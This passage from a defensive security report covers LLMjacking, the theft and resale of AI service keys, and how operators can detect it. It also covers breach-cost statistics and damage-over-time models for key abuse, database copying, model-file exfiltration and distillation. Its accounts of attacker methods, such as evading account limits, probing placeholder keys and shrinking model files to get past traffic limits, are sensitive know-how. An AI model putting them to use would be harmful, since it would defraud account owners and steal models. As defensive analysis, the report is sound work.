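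Brucato and Clark think a language model wrote much of the code. The intruder tried to enter AWS accounts numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321, and one script tried to download a code repository that doesn't exist. These look like an AI's inventions, though a person could have copied the account numbers from a tutorial. According to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that the victim had misconfigured its storage. That reply is consistent with Brucato and Clark's description of the attack, since every step used permissions the victim had granted.

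### How stolen access reaches paying customers

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers incidents handled by Mandiant, the company's incident-response business. By then the trade had split between groups that broke into cloud accounts and groups that ran what Google calls LLM Mixers. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* explains that a mixer pools stolen keys, meters each customer's use and sells subscriptions.

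One mixer, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, when a comparable legitimate plan cost $100 to $250. Google concludes from the price that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. Jet Night also told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims had found the thefts and revoked their keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026) reports discounts of up to 97% elsewhere, and sellers who promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the account.

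Much of the demand has been for role play. Sysdig read prompts from thieves who hadn't checked whether logging was on, and about 95% were role-play conversations, mostly sexual. Thieves who did check are missing from this sample and may have had other uses for the models. The sample also includes a student working on a project about a timetable chatbot at a university in Russia, where sanctions restricted access to hosted AI models. Permiso's *Exploiting hosted models* found sexual chatbot services running on stolen Bedrock access.

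Such prompts would be unmistakable in the example company's log, if the log recorded prompts. The languages might also reveal the theft. Of the prompts Sysdig analysed, 80% were in English and 10% in Korean, with Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese among the rest.

Some resellers look for open servers instead of keys. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe 35,000 attack sessions that the security company Pillar recorded on decoy AI servers in December 2025 and January 2026. Bots scanned the internet for model servers that required no login. Two to eight hours later, machines linked to a marketplace called silver.inc tested what the servers could do. The marketplace sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price.

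The 35,000 sessions are a poor measure of silver.inc's activity. By late January, a separate campaign accounted for 60% of the attack traffic, and Cohen and Fogel don't say how many sessions belonged to each. The decoys also couldn't show a customer using stolen access, so the link to the marketplace depends on shared infrastructure and timing. Operators can look for login attempts with placeholder keys such as "sk-test", which the testing machines tried in case a developer had left one working.

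The ARTEX agents that Amazon found through its decoys used the stolen access themselves. Cybernews reports that they graded each key by whether it worked and what it gave access to, and added the working keys to a shared pool.

### Three weeks on one stolen key

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a theft by criminals thought to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took their target's AI keys from its software vendors and used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and continued an earlier attack on a non-profit. During this period, one member also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

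The theft happened on a vendor's systems, so the key's owner probably had no log of it and could only have noticed the later calls. A few criminals working through a coding assistant may use no more text tokens than a few busy programmers, so the bill may not have jumped as it does when a mixer sells a key to hundreds of people. Anthropic doesn't say how much the key was used or whether the owner noticed.

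The owner also faces more than the bill, because the provider's records would at first link the attacks to the owner's account. A company can reduce this risk by giving each vendor a separate key. If calls using one vendor's key start coming from an address the vendor doesn't use, the company knows which vendor to investigate and can revoke that key without stopping its other software.

### Estimated and observed bills

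The best-known figure for the cost of LLMjacking is $46,000 a day, from Sysdig's first report. Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks, and the figure is a worst-case calculation, not a victim's bill. Brucato assumed that a thief used the full quota of 500,000 text tokens a minute, all day, in four regions. Claude 2 cost $0.008 per 1,000 text tokens of input and $0.024 per 1,000 of output, so Brucato took the average, $0.016:

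500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

The estimate depends on the mix of input and output. At the same quota, a day of input alone would cost $23,040 and a day of output alone $69,120. A larger problem is that the estimate assumes constant use. In mid-2024, Sysdig saw thieves send a few hundred requests on most days, but 61,000 of the total of about 85,000 came in three hours on 11 July. Sysdig's later figure of over $100,000 a day, for the more expensive Claude 3 Opus, is also an estimate.

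Real bills have since reached that level. In Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, Mandiant says it has seen charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. In one case, a thief supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. Help Net Security attributes a bill of nearly $1 million to those calls, which would be about $2 each. Infor.pl links the bill to Jet Night's use of the victim's keys in general, so some of the cost may have come from other days.

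These are the worst of the cases Mandiant handled, and a company that loses $300 to a stolen key is unlikely to hire incident responders. These cases show how large a bill can get, but not what a typical theft costs.

### Comparing the usage signals

An operator can watch for several changes in how an account uses models. Each one can miss a theft or have an innocent cause.

| Signal | Why a theft changes it | When it misses the theft | Innocent cause |
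|---|---|---|---|
| First use of a model | Thieves try whatever the key can reach | The thief uses the chatbot's own model | A developer trying a new release |
| New region | Each region may have its own quota | The thief stays in the usual region | AWS spreading requests across regions |
| Text-token volume | A reseller serves many customers at once | Tiny test requests, or one patient user | A batch job |
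| Odd hours | Buyers live in other time zones | The thief keeps office hours | A job scheduled overnight |
| Spend | It rises with volume and with the model's price | Charges are still small | A switch to a more expensive model |

Spending is the easiest sign to watch but often the slowest to reveal a theft. Suppose the example company's chatbot costs $300 a day, and the company has set an alert for when the month's total reaches $12,000. On the morning of the 3rd, a thief starts spending $200 a day. The alert goes off on the 25th, more than three weeks later. A daily limit of $450 would reveal the same theft on the first day. If the thief spent $100,000 a day, even the monthly alert would go off in under three hours, as long as the billing figures were up to date. Without any alert, the company would learn of either theft from the invoice.

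An alert on the first use of a model needs only one log entry. If the slow thief ran a model that the chatbot never uses, the alert would go off at the first call, when the thief had spent only a small part of that day's $200. The same alert can also detect the first time a key is used to run any model. Truffle Security's *Google API keys weren't secrets, but then Gemini changed the rules* explains that companies used to publish Google Maps keys in their websites, as Google had told them to. When a developer later enabled Gemini in the same project, the old Maps keys could run Gemini too, and the company got no warning. A Maps key that calls a language model for the first time after three years is a clear sign of misuse.

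Fortinet advises acting on a first use only when there is a second signal, such as a new user or an unfamiliar address, while Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a serious incident. Which advice is better depends on the account. Where developers try new models every week, a first use means little without other evidence. In several of Mandiant's cases, though, the AI services had been off until the thieves turned them on, and in an account like that, one activation is enough reason to phone the owner. Companies can also block every model except those on an approved list, so that a thief's attempt to use another model appears in the logs as a refused call.

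Some thieves try to evade these alerts. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one who kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around the limits on each, while checking the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. Counting calls per account would miss most of this traffic. The stream of new accounts should stand out, as should requests for billing data from a program meant to run a model.

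Deleting a stolen key may not stop the thief immediately. PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for 23 minutes, research shows* reports on ten trials by Joe Leon of the security company Aikido. At the rate of the Jet Night case, a thief could make about 24,000 more calls in 23 minutes. The operator should therefore keep monitoring a key after deleting it. The operator should also check new accounts closely, because in one of Mandiant's cases the thief had disguised one as an internal tool for reducing the cloud bill.

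## How time to detection affects the damage

Finding an attack sooner should reduce the damage, but how much depends on how fast the damage happens. The main measurements come from three annual reports on data breaches in general, and AI systems are a small part of what they cover.

### How long breaches last and what they cost

The average data breach cost a record $4.99 million, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), which covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM sponsored it and analysed the results, according to IBM's announcement (2026). Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the researchers held 3,558 interviews.

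The costs in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) are estimates. For the previous edition, interviewees marked each cost on a scale instead of supplying accounting records. The 2025 report also excludes very small and very large breaches, so the largest it covers involved 113,620 records.

Organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports an average cost of $4.32 million for breaches that ended within 200 days and $5.65 million for longer ones.

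IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) also gives a cost of $1,100 an hour. This seems to be the average cost of a breach divided by the number of hours in the 183 days to identification, which comes to $1,136. It is a poor guide to the value of finding a breach an hour sooner, because it would be accurate only if costs built up evenly and a breach found at once cost nothing.

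Mandiant's cases had a much shorter median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. These figures come from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43%.

Mandiant (2026) says the median rose to 14 days because of the number of long, hidden intrusions it handled that year. If more victims of espionage call Mandiant, the median can rise even though every company detects attacks as quickly as before.

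IBM's 183 days is also a mean, while Mandiant's 14 is a median. If six of ten intrusions lasted 14 days and the other four lasted 436, the median would be 14 days and the mean 183. The samples differ too, because Mandiant investigates intrusions, whereas human error or IT failure caused 45% of the breaches in IBM's study, according to figures from Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. A misconfigured server may go unnoticed for longer than a ransomware attack, since ransomware gangs tell their victims about the attack.

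The largest sample is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches reported by almost a hundred contributors, including incident responders, insurers and police. Some victims might have had early warning from leaked passwords. About 73% of ransomware victims had a known credential leak within the year, and half of those had one in the 95 days before the criminals publicly named them. But even small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, and many victims would therefore have had a recent leak by chance.

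### Figures for AI systems

In IBM's 2026 study, 21% of the organisations reported a breach involving an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier. The most expensive kind was model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. It cost $6.07 million on average, compared with $5.89 million for prompt injection.

These averages probably come from few cases. In the 2025 edition, 13% of 600 organisations reported an AI incident, and 17% of those cited prompt injection, which is about 13 organisations. One or two very expensive breaches could change the average for a group that small.

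IBM also studied breaches involving shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. In 2025, these breaches took 247 days to identify and contain, six days longer than the average breach, and cost about $200,000 more. IBM thinks the extra time likely explains the higher cost. The kind of data may also have mattered, since 65% of these breaches exposed customers' personal details, compared with 53% of all breaches.

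### Why faster detection may not explain the lower cost

Company size alone could produce IBM's gap. Suppose a breach costs a small company $3 million and a large one $7 million, however long it lasts. Large companies have more systems to search, so only 40 of their 100 breaches end within 200 days, compared with 70 of 100 at small companies. The short breaches then cost $4.45 million on average and the long ones $5.67 million. The gap is $1.2 million, close to IBM's, even though ending a breach sooner saves no money in this example.

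The type of attack also matters. IBM's 2025 figures show this in the way breaches came to light.

| Who revealed the breach | Days to identify | Days to contain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own security team | 172 | 52 | $4.18 million |
| An outsider with no hostile intent | 190 | 63 | $4.43 million |
| The attacker | 183 | 75 | $5.08 million |

Victims learned of a breach a week sooner when the attacker told them than when a friendly outsider did, yet the breaches disclosed by attackers cost $650,000 more. Attackers often reveal themselves to demand money once they have stolen data or stopped the victim's systems, and learning of the breach quickly doesn't undo that damage.

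The severity of a breach can also affect how long it lasts, because a complicated breach takes longer to contain. Part of the cost is the investigation, which gets more expensive the longer it lasts, even if the attacker left months ago.

Organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security had average breach costs of $4 million and contained breaches in 215 days, according to Emerging Europe. Those that used none averaged $5.93 million and took 280 days. This is the closest comparison here between organisations with and without monitoring, but it isn't specific to AI systems. The organisations also chose their own tools, and those with large, experienced security teams may both buy more automation and contain breaches faster for other reasons.

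IBM calls the difference a saving, and SecureWorld attributes the 200-day gap almost entirely to speed. The study can't support either reading, because the researchers didn't control for such differences. IBM warned in 2025 that the sample was not scientific and probably favoured organisations with mature security programmes. IBM also sells security automation, and Verizon and Google, which owns Mandiant, sell security services.

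Verizon says that randomised trials are the best way to prove cause. A company with many AI projects could run a small one by switching on alarms in a random half of them. Testers would take a key from each project and use it to spend money at a fixed rate. The company would then compare how much they spent in each half before someone disabled the keys.

### A simple model of damage over time

The model below is an illustration, with round numbers in place of measurements. Let *a* be the time from the start of an attack to the alarm, and *b* the time from the alarm to an effective response. If D(t) is the damage after time t, the total damage is:

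D(a + b)

How much an earlier alarm helps depends on the shape of D. The table shows four shapes and includes 14 days because that is Mandiant's median dwell time.

| Attack | Stopped after 1 hour | After 1 day | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key, costing $46,000 a day | $1,900 | $46,000 | $644,000 |
| Database of 46 gigabytes, copied at 10 megabytes a second | 78% copied | All copied | All copied |
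| Model file of 1 terabyte, copied at the same speed | 4% copied, no use yet | 86% copied, probably no use yet | All copied |
| Distillation at 1,640 queries a week | About 10 queries | About 230 queries | About 72% of the gain from 10,000 queries |

**Running costs** grow steadily. Sysdig's worst-case estimate for LLMjacking is $46,000 a day, or about $1,900 an hour. In Anthropic's report, criminals used one stolen key for three weeks. At Sysdig's rate, that would total $966,000, though those criminals may have spent far less. An alarm on the first day would prevent most of that cost, and an alarm after two weeks would still save $322,000.

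Thieves often test a key before using it heavily, so an alarm triggered by the test could alert the operator while the cost is still close to zero. In the decoy experiments the first test came within seconds or minutes, while in Permiso's case heavy use began about 40 days later. The operator can also lower the account's quota in advance, and halving it halves the most a thief can spend per hour.

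**When a database is copied**, the damage stops growing once the copy is complete. At 10 megabytes a second, 46 gigabytes takes 77 minutes, so an alarm that goes off halfway leaves 38 minutes to respond. The intruder who became an AWS administrator in eight minutes would have reached the data before most people could read an alarm. The best chance may therefore be to catch intruders while they are still looking for a way in, as CodeWall was when it caused repeated database errors at McKinsey.

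The operator can also slow the copying. If the database returned at most 1,000 messages a minute to any one account, copying 46.5 million would take 32 days. If an alarm led the operator to stop the copying after 14 days, more than half of the messages would be protected, unless the attacker used several accounts. Even if the attacker copies everything, the company can still change any passwords in the data and warn the people affected.

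### How a limit on outgoing traffic protects a model file

A language model's file consists mostly of its parameters, and a copy with a large part missing is unlikely to work. The thief therefore gains little until the transfer is nearly complete. For a file of size S and a limit of c on outgoing traffic, the transfer takes at least S/c:

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
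| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |

A limit this low needn't interfere with a service that only sends text. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 kilobytes, so 10 megabytes a second is enough for 2,500 answers every second. Backups and copies to new servers need more, but the operator can send them over separate, approved routes.

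The limit gives defenders more time, but this helps only if someone notices the transfer. An alarm that adds up the data sent to each destination could go off at 50 gigabytes, 83 minutes into a theft at full speed, and leave more than 26 hours to respond. Without such an alarm, a thief could finish copying the data before Mandiant's median of 14 days, even under the strictest limit in the table. A spy who stayed for 122 days could take the whole terabyte at 95 kilobytes a second.

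The limit has to cover all routes together, because ten machines sending 10 megabytes a second each could send the full terabyte in under three hours. A thief with enough control of the server could also shrink the file first. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the terabyte to 250 gigabytes and the 28 hours to seven, though the model would lose some quality. The limit gives small models almost no protection: if the example company's message filter were a 500-megabyte file, a thief could send it out in 50 seconds.

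### Why a late ban recovers little from distillation

Distillation has diminishing returns, because later answers tend to teach the copy less than the first ones did. In Khilar's experiment, the student model gained 8.8 points in the first week, from about 1,640 queries, and 15.9 points from 10,000. That is an average of about 5.4 points per 1,000 queries during the first week and about 0.85 per 1,000 after it. A logarithmic curve fits both results:

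gain ≈ 8.8 + 3.9 ln(n / 1,640)

Here n is the number of queries. The curve predicts 11.2 points from 3,000 queries, fairly close to the 10.4 that Khilar measured. According to the curve, a ban after three weeks would leave the attacker with about 13 of the 15.9 points. The provider would have to act within the first few days to prevent most of the gain.

Real campaigns move much faster. At nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's accounts would have sent 10,000 in about five minutes. But Khilar's curve describes one small student model learning school maths, and a large model learning many skills would keep improving for much longer. Even a late ban can also keep the attacker from using the provider's next model. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that a newer model's answers may be more useful to an attacker.

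### What has to happen after the alarm

An alarm does not stop an attack by itself. Suppose a thief with a stolen key runs up charges of $46,000 a day. If the alarm goes off at 6 p.m. on Friday and someone disables the key at 9 a.m. on Monday, the charges for those 63 hours come to about $121,000. A program that disabled the key within a minute of the alarm would reduce that to about $32.

Organisations are often slow to fix weaknesses they know about. Verizon found that companies took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In separate data on suppliers' cloud accounts, fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. Detecting an attack in progress doesn't guarantee a quick response either. In the Binance theft, the attackers made their last transfer nearly four hours after the first, although an alert had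 gone off.

The response also has to match the way the attacker got in:

- Disabling a key stops new model calls, although Google's deleted keys kept working for up to 23 minutes, worth about $735 at the same rate.
- After device-code phishing, the company has to revoke the refresh token and remove any device the thief registered.
- Blocking a destination interrupts a transfer, but the thief may have another address ready.
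- Restoring the last good version of a poisoned document corrects future answers. Employees who have already received a false bank account number still need a warning.

Responders need old logs to find out how the attacker got in. Kutscher describes malware that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep logs for only 90. A company whose logs don't go back to the break-in might remove the malware without fixing the way the attacker got in.

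Even a quick human response may come too late to stop one criminal group from handing its access to another, as happened in many of Mandiant's cases. The median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group still needs time to do damage, so Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent.

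### When an automatic shutdown costs more than it saves

A program can respond in seconds, but it also responds to false alarms. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss prevented by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and C the cost of a mistaken shutdown. Acting automatically saves money on average if:

p > C / (L + C)

Suppose that shutting down the example company's chatbot makes each of 400 employees lose ten minutes of work, and that their time is worth $60 an hour. C is then $4,000. If a person would need two hours to respond, a thief spending $46,000 a day would cost the company another $3,800 in that time. The shutdown is worthwhile only if more than 51% of alarms are real.

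At night, 12 hours might pass before anyone read the alarm, and the same thief would spend $23,000 in that time. A mistaken shutdown might cost $100 because almost nobody would be using the chatbot, so the automatic response would save money even if only one alarm in 200 were real.

An unreliable alarm can still be useful if the response to it is mild. In the earlier example of a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate, under 1% of alarms were real. Assuming the same daytime loss, an automatic response to those alarms is worthwhile only if responding to a false one costs less than about $35. Shutting down the chatbot costs far more, but making one employee log in again costs perhaps a dollar. If an alarm suggests a stolen key, the company could switch the chatbot to a spare and disable the old one, so a false alarm would barely interrupt anyone's work.

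Attackers can also set off automatic responses on purpose. Someone who learns that a few wrong passwords lock an account can lock out the finance department on the day it pays suppliers. If suspicious text in an email shuts down a company's chatbot, anyone who can email the company can take the chatbot offline. Blocking the sender's address or quarantining the email would be safer, because neither stops employees from working.
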